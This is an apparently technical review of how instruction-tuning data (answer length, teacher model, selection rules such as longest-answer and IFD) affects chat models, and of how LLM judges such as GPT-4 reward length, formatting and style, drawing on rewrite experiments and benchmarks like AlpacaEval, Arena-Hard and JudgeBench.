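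Including a single win rate in an average with checkable scores can change which dataset ranks first. In Wang and colleagues' overall average, which includes AlpacaEval, ShareGPT is the best single dataset with 42.0 and CoT comes fourth with 33.9. When the average covers only the five checkable tests, CoT comes first with 39.5 and ShareGPT gets 36.3. CoT consists of language tasks with written-out reasoning, and its lead comes largely from maths.

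### Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca

Two of the twelve datasets come close to a controlled comparison. Peng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, took Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had GPT-4 answer them afresh, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The requests are therefore the same in both datasets and only the answers differ. Wang and colleagues' results for the two 13B models were:

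| | Alpaca | GPT4-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Mean training answer (tokens) | 64.6 | 161.8 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 21.9 | 63.1 |
| MMLU, no worked examples | 45.0 | 46.9 |
| MMLU, five worked examples | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| Grade-school maths | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| Programming, best of ten attempts | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| Programming, one attempt | 14.6 | 15.1 |
| TydiQA | 31.1 | 23.5 |
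| TruthfulQA | 39.8 | 56.7 |

The win rate nearly tripled, while most of the checkable scores moved by a few points. Some of the gains depend on how the test was run. The MMLU gain shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.2 when the prompt includes worked examples, and the programming gain shrinks from 6.7 points to 0.5 when only one attempt counts. In maths, GPT4-Alpaca's model solved 33 of the 200 problems and Alpaca's solved 19, which looks like a real improvement, although both models failed most of the test.

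The rise in win rate shouldn't be attributed entirely to length, because the teacher changed too. GPT-4 was a much stronger model than Davinci-003, so its answers were presumably more accurate as well as longer, and a judge could have good reasons to prefer the model trained on them. The TruthfulQA figures in the table support this. They give the share of answers that were both true and informative, on questions that invite common misconceptions. When Wang and colleagues used prompts designed to provoke hateful text, the share of toxic outputs also fell, from 58.1 percent with Alpaca to 1.2 percent with GPT4-Alpaca.

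The design of AlpacaEval also favours GPT4-Alpaca. Davinci-003 wrote both the reference answers and Alpaca's training answers, so a model trained on Alpaca that imitated Davinci-003 perfectly should win only about 50 percent of comparisons. GPT4-Alpaca's training answers came from GPT-4, a better model than Davinci-003. GPT-4 was also the judge, and it may have favoured answers in its own style.

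Peng and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare 7B versions of the two models on 252 requests. For helpfulness, GPT4-Alpaca's model won 54.12 percent of the votes and Alpaca's won 19.74 percent; the rest were ties. For honesty and harmlessness, ties were the most common result, and Alpaca's model was slightly ahead. GPT4-Alpaca's longer answers may have won on helpfulness because their content was better, or because the crowd workers, like GPT-4, favored longer answers.

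Peng and colleagues also noticed that when a request had a very short correct answer, the student often gave it but added unnecessary, chatty text. Separating the effect of length from that of teacher quality would require varying one without the other. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) attempts this by selecting the longest answers within a dataset.

### A small model that beats a much larger one

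Wang and colleagues' own model, Tülu, shows how much a win rate can differ from ability. They trained it on a mixture of seven of the datasets, including ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca, Flan V2 and CoT. The largest version has 65 billion parameters, five times as many as the 13B models.

| | ShareGPT 13B | Tülu 65B | ShareGPT 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 70.5 | 61.8 | 73.6 |
| MMLU | 49.3 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
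| Grade-school maths | 27.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.4 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| TydiQA | 30.5 | 56.6 | 31.6 |
| Programming, best of ten attempts | 34.1 | 49.4 | 56.2 |

The 13B ShareGPT model had the higher AlpacaEval win rate, but the 65B Tülu beat it by at least 10 points on nearly every test with checkable answers, and by 32 points in maths. Tülu's training mixture combines ShareGPT's long conversations with short answers from converted language tasks, which probably explains much of its lower win rate.

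Part of this may reflect a real difference in ability. AlpacaEval consists mostly of everyday requests that need no arithmetic, and ShareGPT's conversations resemble these requests more closely than Flan's classification tasks do. The 13B model might really be better at drafting an email while being much worse at maths. The tests don't show whether it is, and Wang and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the two models.

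The results in the last column make it harder to accept the innocent explanation as complete. Going from 13B to 65B with the same ShareGPT data more than doubled the maths score and raised MMLU by 12 points, but the win rate rose by only 3.1 points. The 30B version's win rate, 69.1, was slightly lower than the 13B version's. Some of the extra knowledge and reasoning ability should be useful for everyday requests, yet it had little effect on GPT-4's judgements. However, Wang and colleagues cut training conversations for the 30B and 65B models at 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048, which may have made those models less wordy.

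### When people judge acceptability

Wang and colleagues also recruited 18 raters, all researchers at Ai2 or students at the University of Washington, and showed them two anonymous answers to each of 332 instructions. The raters could look things up online. They first judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it followed the instruction, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. They then said which answer was more helpful and whether the difference was clear or slight.

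The human results mostly agreed with AlpacaEval. Raters preferred the 65B Tülu to both its 7B version and a 65B model trained only on datasets without GPT-written answers. The human study therefore gives no reason to dismiss GPT-4's preferences as ones that only a model would have.

The 7B Tülu had a higher win rate than the 65B model trained without GPT-written answers, 48.6 percent against 43.4 percent. But raters found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often, which fits its much higher scores on MMLU (60.4 to 44.8) and maths (60.0 to 25.0). Wang and colleagues thought the larger model more often gave an adequate, if not impressive, answer. Raters look for errors when asked whether an answer is acceptable, but they may prefer the richer of two flawed answers when asked to compare them.

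This is modest evidence, because the raters compared each of these two models only with the 65B Tülu, not with the other, and the preference order comes from GPT-4's judgements. Raters agreed 84 percent of the time on acceptability and 72 percent on preference, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Acceptability was more consistent partly because it offers fewer options.

### Does the pattern hold for newer datasets?

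*Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) independently found a similar split between judged and checkable scores. It compared two LLaMA-2 7B models, one trained on 20,000 examples from Alpaca and the other on 20,000 from P3, a collection of converted language tasks much like Flan. The P3 model had the higher average on six benchmarks (58.2 to 56.9) but scored lower when GPT-4 rated chat skills (45.8 to 60.6). GPT-4 also rated the P3 model as less concise. A simple preference for longer text doesn't easily explain that, so the P3 model may really have been poor at chat.

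The best newer design keeps the requests fixed and changes the teacher, as in the Alpaca pair. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) did this with 20 teachers. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) compared six teachers by training Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from each. Their AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

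| Teacher | Length-controlled win rate (%) | IFEval (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.0 | 37 | 30 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 25.1 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1 | 38 | 33 |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.3 | 29 | 30 |
| Command R+ | 13.4 | 28 | 32 |

Win rates again spread far more widely than knowledge scores, and the two measures rank the students differently. Jamba's student came second on AlpacaEval but last on both checkable tests, while Llama-3.1-8B's student came first on both tests and fourth on AlpacaEval. Feuer and Hegde also tested graduate-level science questions and competition maths, but all six students found these so hard that the small differences between their scores mean little.

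Length can't explain much of the gap between the top student, Qwen's, and Llama-3.3-70B's student. In a sample of 80 replies, Qwen's student wrote answers only about 6 percent longer, but used 808 bold passages against 331 and 149 third-level headings against 32. Each student's formatting closely matched its teacher's. Content also affected the judge's choices. The judge preferred Llama-3.3-70B's own answers to those of Qwen's student, and often cited factual accuracy when the result changed.

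On tests with checkable answers, the relationship between answer length and score now depends on the subject. *OpenDataArena* reports a rank correlation between a dataset's mean answer length and the scores of models trained on it of 0.81 in maths, 0.40 overall and −0.29 in programming. One of its datasets averages more than 14,000 tokens per answer, about 40 times the average for ShareGPT. The datasets with the longest answers probably also have the strongest teacher models, so length may not fully explain the maths scores.

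Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, found only a modest correlation between length and performance. They compared ten datasets on ten base models, using 1,000 examples from each dataset, and averaged scores over tests that mostly had checkable answers. The probability that the base model assigned to the training text predicted performance better than length did.

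Results from two other studies also count against treating length as a sign of quality. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning on one reasoning dataset produced the longest answers of the methods compared, but much lower accuracy. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) proposes a method for choosing 10,000 training examples. The answers it chose averaged a moderate 193 tokens, compared with 282 and 317 for two rival methods, so its gains are unlikely to come from extra length.

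None of these newer comparisons repeats the 2023 calculation with raw win rates and training lengths for the same datasets. What counts as a long answer has also changed. In 2023, GPT4-Alpaca had some of the longest answers available. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on that dataset and on selections from it. On the second version of AlpacaEval, where the reference answers come from GPT-4 Turbo, the raw win rates were between 5.3 and 7.6 percent. Correcting for length roughly doubled them, which suggests that these models lose partly because their answers are shorter than the reference answers.

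## Training on the longest answers: real gain or judge bias?

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca differ in teacher as well as answer length. Selecting the longest answers from a single dataset keeps the teacher fixed. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) did this in *Long Is More for Alignment* and concluded that long answers really do make better training data. They ran more checks for judge bias than anyone else who has selected data this way, though some of the checks are much stronger than others.

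### A thousand answers chosen by length

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000. They compared this model with three others fine-tuned from the same base: one on all of Alpaca, one on LIMA's 1,000 curated examples, and one on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 scored highest for quality, a selection method called AlpaGasus. The models answered 1,030 new instructions, and GPT-4 scored the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders.

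The model trained on the longest answers beat the LIMA model in 46.3 percent of comparisons and lost 28.3 percent, with the rest tied. Yet GPT-3.5 had given most of those long answers 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 5, while AlpaGasus normally keeps only examples that score at least 4.5. The longest answers and the AlpaGasus selection, both taken from Alpaca, barely overlapped.

The advantage depends on the test and the base model. On the second version of AlpacaEval, the model trained on the longest answers had a raw win rate of 3.16 percent, against 2.74 percent for LIMA, a difference of about three instructions out of 805. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, the two models scored 3.96 and 3.95. With the larger Llama-2-13B as the base, GPT-4 preferred the LIMA model.

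The cleanest comparison is with 1,000 random Alpaca examples, because only the selection rule differs. Another judge, Google's PaLM-2, preferred the model trained on the longest answers in 72.1 percent of comparisons and the model trained on random examples in 9.9 percent. The same two models scored 3.96 and 3.74 on MT-Bench, so comparing answers side by side seems to magnify the difference. The preference was much weaker, 39.7 to 31.2 percent, when both sets of 1,000 came from Evol-Instruct, a collection of harder instructions made for the WizardLM models.

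### Checking for length bias

LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca answers, but the Llama-2-7B models trained on each set wrote answers of similar length. Zhao and colleagues argue that length therefore can't be the main reason for the win over LIMA. The Mistral-7B results support this, because the model trained on the longest Alpaca answers wrote less than the LIMA model and still won. But the same comparison makes it doubtful that length made the Alpaca answers good training data. People wrote LIMA's answers and an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, so GPT-4 may have preferred the more familiar style. The LIMA model also tended to repeat itself, for example by listing the same Basel restaurant several times in a holiday plan for Switzerland.

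Zhao and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. For their best Llama-2-7B model, the average length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,801 to 2,478, while the win rate fell from 7.88 to 7.83 percent. They took this as evidence that length alone doesn't affect the result much.

However, the averages are in characters, the unit that *Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses for lengths on this benchmark. At about four characters per token, the old limit already allowed some 8,000 characters. The answers averaged 1,801 characters, so at most 22 percent can have reached the limit, and the real share was probably much lower. Raising the limit could lengthen only those answers. A small model that writes 8,000 characters without stopping has often started repeating itself, and more repetition is unlikely to improve the judge's rating. The test therefore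 provides almost no evidence about whether GPT-4 prefers an ordinary answer of 1,800 characters to one of 600.

Zhao and colleagues also blocked the end marker in the models trained on all of Alpaca and on AlpaGasus until each answer reached 150 tokens. This raised their average answer length to that of the model trained on the longest answers, but GPT-4 and PaLM-2 still preferred that model's answers.

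This is a weak control because a model normally produces the end marker when its answer is complete. If a model answers a question about Argentina's official language in one short sentence but can't stop there, it has to fill more than a hundred tokens with whatever is next most probable, such as repetition, a digression or another question. Hu, Song and colleagues found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects judges through the amount of information in an answer. Forced text adds length but little information, and it may add mistakes. So even a judge biased towards long, detailed answers could reject it.

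To match answer lengths, Zhao and colleagues prompted the rival Mistral-7B models to write a given number of paragraphs. The model trained on all of Alpaca then averaged 197 tokens, against 184 for their own model, which was trained on the longest answers. For the comparison with AlpaGasus, they also asked their own model to use as few words as possible, and it averaged 158 tokens against 143 for AlpaGasus. Both judges still preferred the model trained on the longest answers.

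This is the best of the length controls, because each model still determines where its answers end. Its main weakness is that it matches only average lengths, so a model prompted to write several paragraphs may pad a simple answer and still write too little on a hard question. None of the prompts worked with Llama-2-7B, the base model for the main result.

The agreement of a second judge, PaLM-2, makes it unlikely that the result comes from a peculiarity of GPT-4. It doesn't rule out length bias, since both judges may have it.

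People compared responses to 100 instructions from two models, one trained on the longest answers and the other on all of Alpaca. They were asked to ignore length and an engaging tone. The model trained on the longest answers had a win rate of 71.0 percent across 425 votes. The votes aren't independent, because each instruction received about four, but 71 percent would be clearly above half even with a sample of 100.

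The vote shows that people liked these answers, but length may still have influenced them. On AlpacaEval, the preferred model wrote about three times as much as its rival, and people may not be able to ignore such a difference even when instructed to. The models' training also differed. The full-Alpaca model trained for three passes over its data, with examples cut at 512 tokens, while the other trained for 15 passes over its 1,000 examples, with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

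The human vote and the two tests that adjusted the rivals' length did not include LIMA, so they support the result against other Alpaca models but not the headline score of 46.3 to 28.3 against LIMA.

The last check used four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, on which a longer answer can't raise the score. Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1 before fine-tuning, about one point more after training on the longest answers, and 55.9 after training on LIMA. Training on the longest answers did no general harm to knowledge, but GPT-4 preferred the model trained on them to the LIMA model, which scored higher on these benchmarks.

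### Rewriting the training answers

Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 explain why each of the 1,000 long answers was poor and write a better one "while preserving the same content". In the prompt, they suggested adjusting the level of detail, adding bullet points and using "comprehensive words". They trained new models on the rewritten answers and again measured raw win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Base model and source of answers | Win rate, original answers (%) | Win rate, rewritten answers (%) | Output length, original (characters) | Output length, rewritten (characters) |
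|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.16 | 6.00 | 1,810 | 1,732 |
| Llama-2-7B, Evol-Instruct | 4.09 | 5.12 | 1,866 | 1,289 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 7.13 | 11.74 | 937 | 1,170 |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 4.80 | 8.44 | 1,104 | 1,646 |

For Llama-2-7B, the win rate nearly doubled although the model wrote slightly less. With Evol-Instruct, the win rate rose even though the answers became almost a third shorter. Longer answers therefore can't explain these gains, but they may explain part of the gains for the other two base models, whose answers grew by 25 and 49 percent.

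Style alone may explain the higher scores from GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had added the sort of structure and detail that GPT-4 tends to reward, and the models trained on its rewrites copied it. Rewriting also changed the source of Alpaca's answers from text-davinci-003 to GPT-3.5, a chat model whose style was probably closer to GPT-4's.

The other reading is that clearer answers taught the model better behaviour. A well-organised answer may show more plainly how to address each part of a request, and a model that learns to do this is more useful, so a judge should reward it. The multiple-choice tests give this reading some support, because bullet points can't help a model choose the right option, and the average for Llama-2-7B rose to 56.4 with the rewritten answers, slightly above LIMA's 55.9.

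The gain was very uneven, though. Compared with the base model, the score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 39.0 to 49.6. Scores rose by 3.8 points on the science test ARC and 0.3 on MMLU, but fell by 1.3 on Winogrande, a test of common sense. TruthfulQA accounted for about four fifths of the net gain. The model may have learned GPT-3.5's caution about popular myths, which would be a real but narrow improvement.

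GPT-3.5 may also have corrected errors despite being told to preserve the content, and adding detail changes the content by definition. Both readings are probably partly right. The experiment shows that something other than length can nearly double a win rate, but it can't separate presentation from substance.

### A second study of the same rule

*Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shen, 2024) found much the same advantage using identical training settings for every model, which removes one weakness of Zhao and colleagues' comparison with full Alpaca. Shen reasoned that if fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of answering, the best examples are those that show a helpful style, which includes giving detail.

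Shen summarised GPT-4's verdicts as a winning score, calculated by subtracting losses from wins, dividing by the number of comparisons and adding 1. A score of 1 means both models won equally often, and 2 means the model trained on the longest answers won every comparison.

| Source (number of longest answers) | Against full dataset | Against random selection | Against selection by quality score |
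|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (1,000) | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Dolly (1,000) | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| WizardLM (4,200) | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.06 |

The result for Dolly shows that the rule also works on answers written by people. On the WizardLM data, 1,000 examples weren't enough to beat training on the full dataset, so Shen raised the number to 4,200.

To look for length bias, Shen read 50 of the comparisons that the model trained on long answers had won against the full-Alpaca model. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 preferred the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful, but whether these wins reflect quality or an artefact depends on how much a user values detail beyond what the request needed. A worse answer won because of its detail in only four comparisons (8 percent). However, Shen knew GPT-4's choice and explanation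 before judging, which may have encouraged agreement.

Shen also told GPT-4 not to let length influence its judgements and removed "level of details" from the scoring criteria. The new verdicts agreed with the original ones 94.17 percent of the time. Shen concluded that the original judgements weren't biased, but a judge whose bias persisted despite the instruction would produce the same agreement.

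Selecting by length also changes the mix of tasks in the training set. About 70 percent of the instructions behind Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers asked the model to "write", "generate", "create" or "compose" something. This set therefore contains many more essays and stories than a random sample would, and the advantage of training on it may come partly from that difference in tasks.

On seven benchmarks with checkable answers, the model trained on Alpaca's longest answers averaged 49.9, compared with 47.9 for the model trained on random examples and 47.4 for the base model. The difference from random selection was largest on BIG-Bench Hard, at about six points. This is consistent with a small real gain, but one too small to explain GPT-4's strong preference.

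### When the score corrects for length

Zhao and colleagues reported raw win rates, while three later comparisons used length-controlled ones. Kaur and colleagues tested the longest-answer rule on GPT4-Alpaca. In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) tested it on the same dataset, with about 2,600 examples. In *InstructDiff*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 examples from a pool of 10,000 Alpaca examples.

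| Study and base model | Longest answers (%) | Random answers (%) | All answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues, Mistral-7B, 5,000 examples | 8.92 | 11.10 | 8.64 |
| Fu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.91 | 8.13 | 9.10 |
| Fu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.15 | 16.45 | 8.81 |
| Su and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 11.04 | 5.44 | 8.15 |

The advantage over random selection remains in three of the four rows. With 805 instructions, each score has a sampling error of roughly one point, so only the 5.6-point gap in the last row is large relative to that error. Differences between rows mean little because the studies used different judges and training sets.

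A length correction can still reverse a ranking. Kaur and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. A model trained on the rewritten answers had a raw win rate of 35.23 percent, slightly above the 33.87 percent of a model trained on 1,000 examples built around a list of skills. After the correction, the first model's win rate fell to 19.62 percent and the second's to 27.48 percent.

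Training on short answers can lower a model's win rate even after correction for length. When Kaur and colleagues replaced a fifth of the answers in one of their own datasets with single paragraphs, the student model's average answer fell from 2,817 to 1,746 characters, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 31.57 to 23.93 percent. The shorter answers may have left out useful material, or the length correction may have been incomplete.

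The correction also does not adjust for formatting. Fu and colleagues ran a second judged benchmark, Arena-Hard, with a correction for headings as well as length. On that benchmark, Llama scored higher when trained on the longest answers than on random ones (6.8 percent versus 5.5 percent), but Qwen scored lower (14.3 percent versus 14.7 percent).

On tests with checkable answers, the gain from training on the longest answers depends heavily on the subject. Fu and colleagues found that selecting the longest answers raised the average over six benchmarks by 4.3 points on Llama and 9.2 on Qwen compared with random selection. Most of that gain came from grade-school maths, where the Qwen model trained on randomly selected answers scored only 33 percent, against 77 percent with the full dataset. Such a low score looks more like a failure to give answers in the expected form than a lack of ability.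 Without the maths test, the advantage was about one point or less.

Choosing the longest solutions from a competition-maths dataset gave the worst maths results of any selection rule Su and colleagues tried. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 18.8 on five maths tests when trained on them, compared with 25.8 when trained on randomly chosen solutions. On medical questions, training on the longest answers left Llama-3-8B nine points below the untuned base model. For code, however, choosing the longest answers beat random selection by about two points. Models trained on datasets with longer worked answers tend to score higher on maths, but the longest solutions within a single dataset may be the most rambling, or belong to problems too hard for the model being trained.

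### Length hidden in a quality score

A selection method can favour long answers without measuring length. A popular score called instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, measures how little the request helps a model predict the answer:

$$\text{IFD} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\Delta_t$ is the increase in the log-probability of token $t$ when the model is given the request. The method keeps examples whose scores are high but below 1.

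Late in a long answer, the earlier text already makes the subject clear, so the request adds little information and $\Delta_t$ is often near zero. Suppose the request raises the log-probability of each of the first 20 tokens by 0.5 and has no effect on the rest. A 40-token answer then has an IFD of 0.78, and a 200-token answer has an IFD of 0.95. The longer answer looks like better training data, although the two differ only in length.

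Among the methods that *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* compares with its own, the two that chose the longest answers both use Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD). Han and Huang found that training Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of the WizardLM data selected by IFD, rather than on all of it, raised the raw win rate from 6.02 to 6.34 percent but lowered the length-controlled rate from 14.75 to 12.82 percent. On GPT4-Alpaca, both rates rose, so IFD doesn't select for length alone.

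Matching lengths before training gives a fairer test of a quality score. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) does this for coding agents, which solve programming tasks in many steps. One training set contained examples that scored high for the structure of the work, selected to have the same length distribution as a random set. The model trained on it solved 27.0 percent of test tasks at the first attempt, against 24.8 percent for the model trained on random examples. That improvement was most of the gain from selecting by structure without matching lengths. Training on the shortest examples gave 24.2 percent.

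The same question arises in preference data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that training a reward model on only the longest tenth of the pairs worked better than random selection but clearly worse than choosing pairs by difficulty. The developers of *Olmo 3* instead treated length as a drawback. They trained on preference data with several length cutoffs, kept the best model for each length budget, and chose among these by weighing performance against length and reading sample answers.

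## Experiments that rewrite answers to see what judges reward

Two chat models trained on different data differ in many ways at once, so their win rates can't show which differences a judge rewards. Experimenters can test a single feature more directly by editing an answer to change only that feature, such as its length or tone, and having the same judge score both versions. If the facts and reasoning stay the same, a judge that scores only substance should give both versions the same score on average, so any consistent difference is the effect of the changed feature.

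### Why rewriting can reveal a cause

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences closely matched the number of unique tokens in answers. GPT-4 may have preferred the longer answers for their length, or because they were also better. Adding more judges doesn't settle this, because they may all prefer long answers.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove the point for a simple model of a panel of judges. Each answer has a quality $q$ and a surface feature $c$, such as polish, and the panel's scores for it form a list

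$$x = uq + vc$$

where $u$ and $v$ contain each judge's sensitivity to quality and to polish. If $q$ and $c$ vary independently and by the same amount from answer to answer, exchanging $u$ and $v$ leaves the overall pattern of scores unchanged. Even with unlimited scores, nobody could tell from the judges' agreement which of the two they were responding to.

A rewrite that changes the polish by $\delta$ and leaves the quality alone gives new scores $x'$, and subtracting the old ones gives

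$$x' - x = v\delta$$

When a judge scores two versions of an answer that differ only in polish, the polish must have caused any difference in score, because the content is equally good in both. A statistical correction for length has no such pairs to compare, so it must rely on correlations and assumptions.

The argument fails if the rewrite also changes quality by some amount $\eta$, because the difference is then $u\eta + v\delta$, which mixes the two effects again. This happens easily, since shortening an answer may remove a useful warning and lengthening it may add a new claim, true or false.

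Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, screened their rewrites for this problem. They took pairs of answers that people had ranked, added a feature such as length or confident wording to the worse answer, and weakened or removed it in the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers kept a pair only if Gemini's choice still matched the human ranking. Of 500 pairs for each stylistic feature, between 291 and 397 remained, with the fewest for length. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is itself an LLM judge, and the researchers dropped the pair whenever extra length misled it, so their results probably understate the bias.

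### One model's answers, rewritten four ways

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Style Outweighs Substance*, which also introduced SOS-Bench, a benchmark with definite answers. They used Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares each model's answers to 500 requests with those of an early GPT-4. They altered all the answers of their top-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, in one of four ways, had the judge score them again, and expressed the loss as a percentage of the original score.

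| Version | Change to every answer | Loss in score |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | Repetitive wording, with no synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| Wrong | One important fact changed | 13% |
| Concise | As compressed as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | An obnoxious, irritating tone | 96% |

A model that originally won half of its comparisons would still win 43.5 percent with an error in every answer, but only 18.5 percent with compressed answers and 2 percent with sarcastic ones.

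GPT-4o-mini wrote the bland, concise and sarcastic versions, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claim. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, for example changing "always" to "never". To save money, they also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. If it favoured its own wording, the losses for the three versions it wrote would have been larger with another judge.

The 63 percent loss probably reflects more than length. An answer compressed as far as possible tends to lose examples and explanations even if every claim survives, and a reader might want them. The figures also don't measure how the judge weighs accuracy against tone, because sarcasm affects every sentence while the error affects one fact in a long answer. They do show that one serious error in every answer barely lowered the model's score.

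### Did the judge notice the error?

GPT-4o-mini may have noticed the wrong facts and given them little weight, or it may not have noticed them at all. Zhou and colleagues call a failure to detect a mistake a judgement error and reserve the word "bias" for a systematic response to irrelevant features. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, measured the ability to detect mistakes while keeping differences in style small. They built the test as follows:

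1. They took difficult questions on academic knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, all with answers that a program can check.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
3. They kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and paired the two. They removed answers that the program had rejected only because of their format.
4. A judge compared each pair in both orders. It scored a point for choosing the right answer twice, or once with a tie in the other order.

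The main version has 350 pairs. Since one model wrote both answers, a judge can't succeed by recognising a favourite model's style. The right answers averaged 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561, so always choosing the longer answer shouldn't help much either. But Tan and colleagues matched only the averages, so the answers in a given pair can still differ in length.

With Arena-Hard's judging instructions, GPT-4o-mini scored 50.0 percent, GPT-4o 56.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3. Tan and colleagues treat 50 percent as the result of guessing. That is a little high, because a judge that guessed separately for each order of the answers would often contradict itself and score only 25 percent. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, with 75.4 percent for o1-preview and 80.9 for o3-mini at its highest setting.

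Given its low score, GPT-4o-mini could plausibly have missed many of the errors in the Arena-Hard answers, although a change from "always" to "never" is probably easier to spot than a subtle mistake in a hard problem. A judge that can't check the content has to rely mostly on presentation, much like the crowd workers who rated imitation models in 2023.

A drawback of using one model to write both answers is that the pairs are especially hard for that model to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3 percent on GPT-4o's answers but 44.8 percent on its own. Claude's mistakes also seem harder to detect in general, which would explain some of this drop, since GPT-4o scored 53.9 percent on Claude's answers and 56.6 percent on its own.

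### Marks for style and the halo effect

Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate each answer overall and on five criteria. They correlated the scores on each criterion with the overall scores across models, and averaged the correlations over four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
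| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style far more weight than their instructions call for. But the same figures could come from a halo effect, in which a judge forms a general impression and then gives every criterion a similar mark. "Style" is vague, so its mark may repeat the overall verdict. The high correlations for completeness and correctness also fit this explanation.

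A halo that affects only the less visible criteria would explain the whole table about as well as a preference for style does. Judges clearly didn't give conciseness the same mark as everything else, but a halo could still produce that difference because conciseness is easy to see. A judge that favours a two-page answer can rate it as stylish, complete and correct without obvious contradiction, but can hardly rate it as concise.

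The correlations could also arise without a halo effect, because they compare whole models, and a more capable model may both write better and make fewer mistakes. So the table can't establish how much weight the judges gave to style. The sarcastic rewrites are better evidence that style matters, because they changed the tone and were meant to leave the facts alone. A direct test for a halo effect would check whether the mark for correctness also falls when only the tone changes.

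### Judges now differ on length

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five newer judges on pairs whose two answers were meant to be equally good. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In other pairs, one answer was in plain prose and the other in Markdown, the markup that chat models use for headings, bold text and bullets. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other. Zero means no preference, and +1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer.

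| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude preferred the shorter answers by six pairs out of 50, which could be chance unless most of the other pairs were ties. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with differences of 22 and 20 pairs, are much less likely to be chance. Some of the longer answers may still have contained something useful, which would make a preference for them partly reasonable.

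Soumik also cut 25 answers off partway and paired each with its complete version. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 22 of the 25 pairs. For Claude and GPT-4o, this is good evidence that they value completeness without rewarding padding. It is weak evidence for Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also prefer the complete versions.

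Scoring answers one at a time seems to reduce the effect of length. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a few explanatory or linking phrases to answers, and human raters confirmed that the edits preserved quality. The average score Llama-3.1-8B gave as a judge rose by only about 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 10. These additions were much smaller than Soumik's, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the models that Zhao and colleagues trained on Alpaca's longest answers also had a much larger advantage when answers were compared side by side than when they were scored separately.

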